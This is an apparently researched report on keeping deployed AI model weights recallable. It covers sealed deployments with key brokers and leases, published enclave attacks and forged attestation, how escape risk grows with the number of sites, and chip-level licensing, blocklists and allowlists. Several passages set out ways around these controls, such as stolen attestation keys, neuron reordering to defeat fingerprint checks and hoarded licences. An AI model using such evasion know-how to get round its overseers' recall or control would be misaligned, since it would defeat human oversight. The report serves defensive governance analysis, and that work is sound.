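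The developer can recover some of its power by putting an expiry date on the policy, so that the local service releases keys only while it holds an unexpired policy signed by the developer. This fits the requirement in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* that an installation "fail closed", withholding the key whenever the evidence or the policy does not match. Local machines would renew their leases with the local service, which would renew its own authority with the developer. Because the two delays add up, a machine with a 24-hour lease under a seven-day policy could run for almost eight days after the developer decides to withdraw access, if it renews just before the policy expires. The service could prevent this by shortening the last leases to end with the policy.

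### Sites with no network

Some sites are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection. Google Cloud offers an air-gapped version of its on-premises platform, Google Distributed Cloud. Cirrascale, a company that sells the platform, offers to run Gemini in air-gapped form.

Attestation can work behind an air gap. The verifier normally goes online to fetch the expected measurements of genuine NVIDIA firmware and a list of revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local service that stores copies of both. The stored list will not include certificates revoked after it was copied, so a machine with a known security problem may continue to pass. The copies also expire, and NVIDIA's acceptance tests require attestation to fail when they do. Someone must therefore bring in new copies from time to time, which gives NVIDIA, but not the model's developer, a slow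 way to prevent new launches.

A developer can keep a model at such a site recallable by having leases delivered by hand. If a courier brings a signed 90-day lease every 60 days, then by the same arithmetic as before, a recall would take 60 days on average and 90 at most, and the site could cope with a delivery that was 30 days late. This would be quick enough to retire an outdated version but far too slow for a model found to help its user attack power grids.

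Shorter leases need more frequent deliveries, and some customers won't accept a lease of any length. A navy is unlikely to install a model that stops working if a ship stays at sea too long. Without a lease, the encryption only stops the model from being copied to other machines. To recall the model, the developer would have to ask the navy to delete it.

### The off-switch of 2023

The idea of leasing a sealed model predates NVIDIA's blueprint. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a working demonstration. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, built it with Mithril Security, a French start-up. In the demonstration, an "AI borrower" wants to run a valuable model on its own machines, but the "AI custodian" that owns the model does not trust the borrower with the weights.

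The demonstration packaged the model in an enclave on Intel processors. The borrower could not read the weights, and the custodian received reliable figures on how much computing the borrower did with the model. The custodian also had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. It was meant to stop a model that was already running, which went further than the key refusal in NVIDIA's tests.

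The institute suggested that the United States might one day lease advanced models to allied countries this way. It acknowledged that the demonstration was not ready for use, because it ran on CPUs, which are much slower than GPUs for this work, and some attacks on the hardware still needed fixes. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have since solved most of the speed problem. The institute published the code so other developers could build on both the enclave and the off-switch.

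### A standard for the key broker

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding when and where a customer's machine may decrypt a model. A shared standard could let a developer state its conditions once and have them apply on hardware from several makers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview version with a specification, a software kit and 91 tests.

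The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. The machine obtains a single-use challenge and produces an attestation that binds the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a transport key specific to that launch. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates and whether the evidence is fresh, then encrypts the model's key so that only this launch can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this affects a running machine only if it has to check again.

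OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the customer's machine as one ordinary program on one computer, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the program follows the standard, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to put its model on. Even valid evidence is worthless if an attacker has physically extracted a chip's signing key.

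### Protecting the customer's data from the provider

Many products use the same hardware to protect users' data instead of the model's weights, and their marketing is similar. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish confidential-model systems, which hide the weights from whoever runs the machine, from confidential-data systems, which hide the user's prompts and the model's answers. A product can do either or both, but only hiding the weights helps a developer recall a model.

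Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added enclaves to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read what a customer sends. The customer uses the attestation report to check Cohere's software before trusting it with data. In NVIDIA's design, whether the customer's machine gets the developer's key depends on the attestation evidence. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique described the difference by saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer."

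*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing private inference in November 2026. Private inference, too, protects users' prompts. OpenAI can recall a model served this way by switching it off, as it could any hosted model, and the enclave does not add to that ability.

To judge a claim about "confidential AI", a reader can start with who receives the attestation report and what that party can refuse to do if the report fails verification. The product protects privacy if a customer receives the report and can refuse to send data. If the report goes to a broker that can withhold the weights, the developer has at least part of what it needs for a recall.

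### The cost in speed

Encryption slows a model down, and how much depends heavily on the software. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the slowdown on servers with eight GPUs from NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. With software adapted for confidential mode, the time between tokens (words or parts of words) rose by as little as 1%. With an unadapted version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, it rose by about 30% when the server was busy and by more than 100% when it had few requests. Training slowed by 18% to 32%.

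In confidential mode, the GPU still does its arithmetic at full speed, and the delay comes from communication with the main processor. Data and commands have to be encrypted and passed through a shared staging area. On a Blackwell GPU, the time to issue one command grew from 7.4 to 26 millionths of a second, and a model may need hundreds or thousands of commands for each step. The main processor can also have to wait to read each finished token before it prepares the next step. Adapted programs bundle the commands and move the waiting to a separate worker so other work can continue.

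NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on Blackwell GPUs with adapted software. Encryption reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss across the 14 test settings was just under 4%, compared with the 2% implied by the company's advertised 98% of normal performance. A customer who needed 100 GPUs without encryption would need about 104 with it.

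Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells access to models in enclaves, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. But their results for adapted software agree fairly well, and Tinfoil also published the unflattering figures. For a customer with up-to-date software, speed is a weak objection to this kind of deployment.

The hardware requirement is a more serious limit. NVIDIA's blueprint supports server GPUs such as the H100 and B200, which laptops do not have. A developer can therefore use this design to distribute an encrypted model to a bank, but not to release a model that anyone can download and run.

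The developer also has to trust the chip maker. Verma and Drean could not explain several of their measurements because NVIDIA keeps the relevant firmware secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) also had to reconstruct how the system worked to study its security. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they call the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Which frontier developers ship weights this way

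Google has gone furthest with this approach. By August 2025, it was offering Gemini 2.5 on Google Distributed Cloud, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 running in its confidential mode on Dell servers. It also said that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' premises with the same protection for the weights. Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* identifies the models as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok.

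Anthropic followed on 2 December 2026, when Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. The models run in what Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls AI Factories, for which the customer provides the building, power and network connection, and AWS installs and operates the computers. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in a few regions, and names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early user. OpenAI's models are becoming available through the same service, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

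Amazon told reporters that AWS's isolation hardware, Nitro v7, is one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' premises (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). However, Wheatley and Сизов describe protection for the customer's data, which neither Amazon nor Anthropic can read, rather than a key that Anthropic releases only after attestation.

Recalling a model from an AI Factory probably depends more on AWS than on encryption. AWS operates the machines and, according to Business Quarter, still manages them through one of its ordinary cloud regions. As long as that connection works, AWS should be able to withdraw a model much as it would in its own data centres. But the computers are in the customer's building, so a developer relying on this arrangement for a recall would want to know how long Claude keeps working after the customer disconnects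 them.

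## How sealed deployments fail and how many sites are too many

A sealed model stays recallable only while nobody can get the weights out of the machine that runs it. That machine is often in the customer's own building, where chip makers don't promise that their enclaves will stay secure.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves for virtual machines, explains that users need not trust the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. They must still trust whoever physically hosts the hardware, because someone with special equipment and access to the running machine can break the protection. In a public cloud, one company usually runs the hypervisor and hosts the hardware. Users distrust its software but rely on it not to tamper with the machines, which is reasonable for a large company with physical security and a reputation to lose. A bank running a model on its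 own servers also fills both roles, but the bank is the party that the developer wants to keep away from the weights.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have published at least four physical attacks on enclaves since September 2025. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, which a customer already has on its own machines.

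The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven puts the cost of the Battering RAM board at under €50. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The Hacker News (2025) notes that an attacker could fit WireTap's interposer before the server is delivered.

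A month later, the TEE.fail attack extended the threat to the DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could build the equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of parts to $159 in *DDRop* and released the designs. The times below for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer who builds systems on enclaves.

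| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access, about 15 minutes | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
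| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit, then software only | $159 in parts | On TDX, another virtual machine's memory and forged reports |

SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine.

Some attacks need no interposer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The chip derives its attestation keys from that secret, so Shen and Qin could forge a valid report for any firmware version.

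In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack that can also forge reports and can read and change a virtual machine's memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a recent AMD processor. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the computer), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. An intruder might struggle to get all of these, but a customer who owns the machine already has them. Skyfall, published the same week, requires only control of the hypervisor, and it recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. An attacker could try the same technique on a model's decryption key.

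None of these attacks broke into a GPU, where the weights are held most of the time. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs hold the weights unencrypted and rely on access controls to keep other programs out. But an attacker can instead target the main processor, which decrypts the weights before they reach the GPU.

### What a stolen attestation key opens

An attacker who breaks into one enclave gets whatever that machine holds, but a stolen attestation key lets an attacker obtain a model without a protected machine.

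The thief can write and sign a report describing a properly sealed machine that runs the approved software. The signing key is genuine, so the signature is valid and the key broker sends the decryption key. The thief then opens the weights on an ordinary computer, where no program enforces a lease or erases anything.

Tightening the policy doesn't help much, because if the developer retires a flawed software image, the thief can write a new report with the replacement's measurement. The same key may also unlock the developer's next model, or another developer's model, for as long as the brokers for those models accept reports from that chip.

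Chuang and colleagues tested this on software that checks both the main processor and the GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running their programs with no enclave. A broker that checks two signed reports can still be wrong about the machine if one report is forged and the other comes from another computer.

The connection that carries the secret can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer should therefore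 ask how its broker ensures that the key goes to the machine it has just checked.

### The chip makers' replies

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) pointed out that it had never promised that its memory encryption would protect against such physical attacks. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier normally given to a security flaw. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

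This is a fair answer to a company that rents servers from a well-guarded cloud, but for a developer who ships sealed weights to a customer's building, it amounts to an admission that the makers did not design these enclaves to stop a determined owner. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026.

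Intel recommends a stronger memory-protection mode, available on recent processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would keep a DDRop attacker out of other people's virtual machines but would not stop the attacker from forging a report for their own machine. The forged report is the more serious problem for a key broker.

Another answer is to revoke compromised keys, so that brokers refuse the chips those keys came from. But someone must first discover the theft, and Sakurai notes that the maker may then take time to act. Revocation also doesn't protect weights that the thief has already opened.

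Makers can repair flaws in firmware, and a broker can require the repaired version, but customers may have to wait for it. AMD listed a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 but did not plan to give server makers the matching platform update until December. On EPYC Milan, someone who has the root secret can forge a report that lists any firmware version, so requiring new firmware doesn't stop them. A cautious broker would have to refuse every chip of that generation, including those owned by honest customers.

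The remaining option is to guard the sites, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) observes that an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of where a machine is. A server in a guarded data centre looks the same as one in an attacker's garage. Under Sakurai's remedy, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips, and the broker compares the certificate with the chip identified in the report. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors. It would defeat a thief who extracts a key from a second-hand server, because no trusted organisation has vouched for that chip. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip's maker.

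Sakurai assumes, though, that when an organisation vouches for its own machines, attackers cannot reach them. This is plausible when a cloud company vouches for its own data centre. But when a customer vouches for servers on its own premises, the developer again has to trust the customer.

### Signs of a break-in

Fitting an interposer normally means shutting the server down and opening it. The developer may see a missed lease renewal followed by a new request for the key. But ordinary maintenance produces the same signs, and the cameras, door logs and visitor records belong to the customer.

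The equipment has also become harder to spot. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the server's memory, which an attentive operator might have noticed. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After reading a victim's memory, it could restore the original data, leaving the virtual machine running with its attestation status unchanged. KU Leuven says Battering RAM need not leave any trace either.

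A forged report may leave signs at the broker. The developer could look for more launches than the customer has machines, two simultaneous leases for one chip, or requests from an unfamiliar network address. These checks would catch a careless thief, but a thief needs the decryption key only once and might avoid notice by requesting it when the real server was due to restart.

The forum post argues that a physical attack in a guarded data centre is hard to keep secret because a chain of people must get the equipment in, use it and carry the data out. A government may be able to act more quietly through legal demands. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that similar pressure on both a cloud company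 and a chip maker could defeat an enclave, although it acknowledges that the part about chip makers is speculative.

A developer might learn that a sealed model's weights were stolen only when they appear on a file-sharing site, and might never learn of the theft if the thief keeps them private. Years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

### How the risk grows with the number of sites

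The developer has to keep the weights safe at every site for as long as the model matters, because a single theft is enough to defeat recall. Revoking the keys after a theft would stop customers who followed the rules, but not whoever has the stolen copy.

Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance per year of losing the weights, and that the sites are independent, meaning that a loss at one does not make a loss at another more likely. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the figure is only an illustration. The chance that one site gets through a year safely is 0.995. For n sites over t years, the chance of at least one escape is

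1 − 0.995^(n × t)

| Sites | Chance of an escape in one year | Chance of an escape in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 7% |
| 20 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 78% |
| 500 | 92% | More than 99.9% |

At 139 sites, an escape within the first year becomes more likely than not. A developer willing to accept a 10% chance of an escape over three years could supply only seven sites.

Better security at each site helps, but the level required rises quickly with the number of sites. To keep the yearly chance of at least one loss at 10% with 500 sites, each site would need a yearly risk of about 0.02%, or one loss in roughly 4,700 years, and no audit could establish that a bank's server room is that safe.

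### Flaws that many sites share

Many of the sites use the same few processors, so they are not really independent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three families of Intel server processors as exposed to the TEE.fail attack. StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026, affects five generations of AMD processors, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. Anyone who learns to exploit such a flaw can use it at any site with an affected chip.

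If the whole 0.5% came from a flaw that opened every site together, the yearly chance of an escape would be 0.5% whether there were 20 sites or 500, and the table would be too pessimistic. In reality, shared flaws add to the risk from local dangers such as a bribed technician.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw common to all the sites and uses it to steal the weights from at least one. The yearly chance of an escape becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.995^n. For 500 sites it stays at about 92%, for 20 sites it rises from 10% to 14%, and for a single site it rises from 0.5% to 5.5%. Reducing the number of sites no longer makes the risk negligible, so a developer with a handful of sites should worry more about the security of the chip than about that of any one building.

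The evidence on whether 5% is reasonable is mixed. Researchers published at least eight attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves between September 2025 and November 2026. These were laboratory demonstrations, and a thief would still have to use one at a site that held the weights. But attackers may know of a flaw long before the public does. In 2021, AMD briefly acknowledged a weakness without giving technical details, and five years later Shen and Qin published what they describe as the first successful exploit of it.

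Someone must also be willing to exploit a shared flaw, and 500 customers are more likely than five to include such a person. Using several makers' chips would keep one flaw from exposing every site, but it would also give a thief more kinds of chip to attack. Since one escaped copy is enough to defeat a recall, a developer would usually do better to use the strongest chip at every site.

### Who can receive sealed weights

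The defensible choice for a model that must remain recallable is a few data centres whose operators don't want to take the weights and can keep others away from the machines. The forum post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's data centres. The developer should have someone check who can open the racks and where replacement parts come from, and should restrict the broker to a list of known chips. The AWS AI Factories that now run Claude are an intermediate case, and their security depends largely on who can reach the machines when Amazon's staff are away.

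When hundreds of firms hold a model, sealing is more likely to delay an escape than to prevent one. It still stops employees from casually copying the file and makes careless customers install updates. But the developer should send only a model whose permanent release it could tolerate. A model that could help an attacker bring down a power grid should not be placed in 500 private server rooms, whatever the contract or broker policy.

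Consumer devices are even worse because they lack the GPUs that offer a confidential mode. Intel once sold consumer processors with a version of SGX that resisted the memory attacks better than today's server version, but Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Darkbloom, which runs AI models on other people's Macs, relies mainly on Apple's operating system to keep each Mac's owner from accessing the work. The forum post compares this to trusting that nobody can break into a locked-down program from the computer that runs it.

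Machine-learning models in phone apps run on devices the developer doesn't control, and simple techniques can often extract them. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The researchers tried simple extraction techniques on apps that did, and succeeded with 66%. Many of the models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

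Most of those apps lacked protection as strong as a server enclave. A developer could protect the weights better today, but the number of devices would still make a leak likely. If each of a million phones had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%. A developer deciding whether to put a model on consumer devices should treat doing so as publishing the weights.

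## Using chips as the point of control

Once someone has a readable copy of the weights, a key broker can no longer stop the model. But the copy still needs chips to run on, and people cannot duplicate a chip the way they can a file. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that work only with permission, or that cannot run particular models.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why chips are an attractive point of control. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect the chips in phones or cars.

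Most of these proposals are meant to stop somebody from training a dangerous new model, which takes thousands of chips. A recall has to stop people from running an existing model, which may take a dozen, so a scheme that works well against secret training can still do little for a recall.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows after a set amount of work unless it receives a new signed licence. The licence is a small file that someone can carry to the chip, so the chip needs no internet connection. Intel's On Demand programme already does something similar for commercial reasons, requiring customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor.

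In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a version that a manufacturer could add to existing AI chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device.

1. A regulator writes a licence that contains a chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of work. It signs the licence with its private key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
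3. The chip checks the regulator's signature, compares the device number with its own, and makes sure the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a counter and begins to work normally.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses all computation.

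To withdraw permission, the regulator stops issuing licences. It does not have to send the chip a stop command, which the owner could block. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

### What the chip must already have

Petrie's design depends on three security features. Secure boot prevents the chip from running firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot alone would still let an owner reinstall a genuine older version with no licence check, so the chip also needs rollback protection. The chip stores the lowest permitted version number in a counter that can only increase, and rejects older versions. Finally, the chip must keep the device number and the last licence number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Otherwise the owner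 could restore the memory's earlier contents and reuse the same licence.

Petrie inferred that the H100 has all three features from NVIDIA's product brief, which lists firmware authentication and rollback protection. He did not know how much secure memory was free, and a shortage could limit the speed of a recall. The chip could record licences in a bank of tiny fuses that it can blow but never restore, with perhaps tens or hundreds of bits unused. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years could receive 100 licences, so each would have to last 18 days on average. With 20 spare bits, each would have to last three months. In this design, switching the chip off also forfeits the rest of the current licence, which would use up the fuses faster.

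Petrie also describes a way round the shortage. The chip generates a request containing random data each time it starts, and the regulator signs that request. The chip then needs no record of past licences, because an old licence will not match a new request.

He estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates the tamper resistance of such firmware-based licensing as low. If the manufacturer signs and releases a flawed version, owners who refuse later updates can exploit the flaw indefinitely. An attacker can also install altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), this can make the check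 pass by mistake on chips that lack protection against it.

Petrie thought physical attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which is somewhat reassuring for a regulator worried about a secret training run. But 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of Llama 3.1 405B uncompressed, and a hostile holder could spend weeks attacking so few chips.

### How long a refusal takes to stop the chip

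The delay depends on the size of the licence and on what the chip counts. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that allow a set number of operations, meaning individual calculations. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and its owner keeps it at 40% of that rate. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^21 operations.

A licence for 10^21 operations therefore lasts about a month. If the regulator refuses to issue another just after the owner has loaded one, the chip keeps working for that month. If the owner uses the chip at a tenth of the rate, it keeps working for almost ten months.

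| Average use of the chip | Time on a licence for 10^21 operations | Time on a licence for 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 days | 3 days |
| 4% | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 0.4% | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A licence for a fixed number of operations lasts until the holder uses them up, unlike a lease on a sealed model, which ends on a set date regardless of use. A hostile holder can therefore make the licence last by saving the chip for the most important jobs. Llama 3.1 405B needs about two operations per weight, or 8.1 × 10^11 operations, to produce a token. A licence for 10^21 operations on each of 16 chips would cover nearly 20 billion tokens, which is probably far more than an attacker would need to plan a break-in.

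Petrie chose to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they track the time a chip is in use. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. An owner could make the licence last longer by slowing the clock. Running fewer jobs while the chip stays on would extend it much less than it would extend a licence that counts operations.

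Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so an owner who expects a refusal could save several for later. He suggests that regulators demand a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its earlier licences, before they issue more. A regulator planning for a recall should also keep each licence small and give it an expiry date, although the chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot change.

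### A refusal stops everything on the chip

An offline licence covers the chip and all the work it does. If a hospital group runs a withdrawn model, a billing system and a program that reads scans on the same servers, refusing the next licence would stop all three. At a cloud company, it could stop the work of hundreds of customers who had never used the withdrawn model.

The regulator also has to know whose licences to refuse. The chip's counter records how much it has worked, but not which model it ran. Petrie suggests that the application form could ask about the chip's owner, location and purpose, but a hostile holder would lie. He also mentions delaying licences for everyone in response to very dangerous capabilities. The regulator would then not need to identify hostile holders, but it would shut down a large part of the economy's computing to stop one model. A government might do that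 in an emergency, but it is unlikely to do so to retire a model that gives wrong drug doses.

A partial restriction would do less damage. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a licence could lose only some of its abilities, such as fast communication with other chips. A small model on one chip would keep running, while a large model spread over 16 chips would slow down. But the slowdown may not be enough for a recall. Engineers can divide a model by layers, so that each chip passes the next only an intermediate result small enough for a slow connection. Compressed to half a byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B also fits on three of the 80-gigabyte chips.

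### Sealed chips that enforce rules

A more ambitious proposal, called flexHEG, would let a chip apply rules to particular models. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that all data and instructions must pass through. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

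The enclosure would also contain the chip's memory, so an attacker would have to break it open before fitting an interposer like those used against today's enclaves. IBM already sells sealed processors for cryptography that meet the highest US government rating for physical security. AI chips are harder to seal because they produce so much heat. According to the 2024 report, a chip giving off 700 watts through two centimetres of copper would be 42 °C hotter than the outside surface.

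FlexHEG could keep a model on a chosen set of machines. Each device has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key that never leaves the enclosure. Before the weights leave the device that trained them, its second processor encrypts them with the public key of the device that will run them, so a stolen copy is useless on any other device. This resembles what the key broker does, but the protection would start during training and would not depend on the customer's server.

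To recall the model, the authority in charge would issue new rules that block it on the devices. An owner might ignore the new rules, so the 2024 report suggests that each device should stop working unless it is updated regularly, for example every three months. The withdrawn model would then stop running within three months. Owners who installed the update could still use their devices for other work, which is an advantage over refusing a licence for the whole chip.

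The same hardware can also make a recall impossible. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading country could give another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model to calm an arms race. The recipient could use the model but not read or alter it, and the leading country could not withdraw access. Anyone assessing such a system should therefore ask which rules the devices enforce and who can change them.

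Encrypting a model for named devices only works if its readable weights have never left those devices. To stop Llama 3.1 405B from running, the second processor would have to recognise the model when somebody loaded an unencrypted copy, which anyone may already have.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A chip that checks models could use a blocklist and run every model not on it, or use an allowlist and run only the models on it.

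The simplest way to put a model on a blocklist is to record a fingerprint of its file, like those that attestation uses for software. If someone slightly changes a single weight, the model gives practically the same answers, but the fingerprint no longer matches. Such a list would stop careless holders, who run the file unchanged, but a hostile holder could get past it with a few lines of code.

A looser check could look for weights that are similar but not identical, which would also catch many fine-tuned derivatives. But a holder can evade this check by reordering the units in one layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers. A designer could program the check to undo the reordering, but holders would then look for another way around it. Loose matching would also create false alarms. Muse Spark Open and the hosted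 Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, so a check meant to stop one might stop the other.

It is also difficult for a chip to identify the model it is running. The chip receives blocks of numbers to multiply, which could belong to a language model or a weather forecast, and when a model is divided among 16 chips, each receives only part of it. Petrie and colleagues raise a related problem with systems built from several smaller networks. A chip running one of these networks has no straightforward way to detect that the network is part of a larger system.

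An allowlist deals with altered copies much better, because a copy with a new fingerprint is no longer on the list. The 2026 forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that a GPU refuse to load any model without a certificate from a safety authority, much as a browser warns people about websites that lack a valid certificate. But a GPU's owner may want to defeat the check, whereas people who use a browser want its check to work. The post suggests putting the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for using its GPUs, but that software runs on the owner's computer, so signed firmware or the chip itself would be safer.

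The drawback of an allowlist is that every new model needs permission. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records creates a new set of weights at each training step. The forum post acknowledges that requiring permission could obstruct research and harmless experiments, and suggests applying the rule only to models judged dangerously powerful. The chip would then have to determine whether an unlisted model was powerful, which is harder than checking a certificate. Size is a rough guide at best, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's skill to a small one.

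Petrie and colleagues propose a different way to limit the burden. Authorities would approve popular models and common scientific simulations in advance, and chips would run these without a licence, so most users would never have to apply for one. Only people who wanted to run other software, mainly developers, would need a general licence. But anyone with a general licence could also run a withdrawn model, so the authorities would have to trust every licence holder.

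| Situation | Blocklist of file fingerprints | Allowlist of file fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs an exact copy of a withdrawn model | The chip refuses it after receiving the new list | The chip refuses it once its approval ends |
| Someone alters the copy slightly | The chip runs it | The chip refuses it |
| Someone makes a harmless fine-tuned model | The chip runs it | The chip refuses it until the authority approves it |
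| The owner blocks updates to the list | The withdrawn model keeps running unless the old list expires | The withdrawn model keeps running unless its approval expires |

Either kind of list needs an expiry date to support a recall. Petrie and colleagues considered permanent approvals for some models, to protect owners from an authority that abused its power, but warned that such approvals are risky because a model's full danger may emerge only later.

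### Chips outside the scheme

Rules built into new chips do not affect the chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimated how long new hardware would take to replace the old in frontier AI development. They allowed one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

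Even the later date is optimistic for a recall, because a chip too slow to train the newest models can still run an existing one, and a hostile holder will accept slow answers. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that the stock of chips without controls grows while the controls are being developed.

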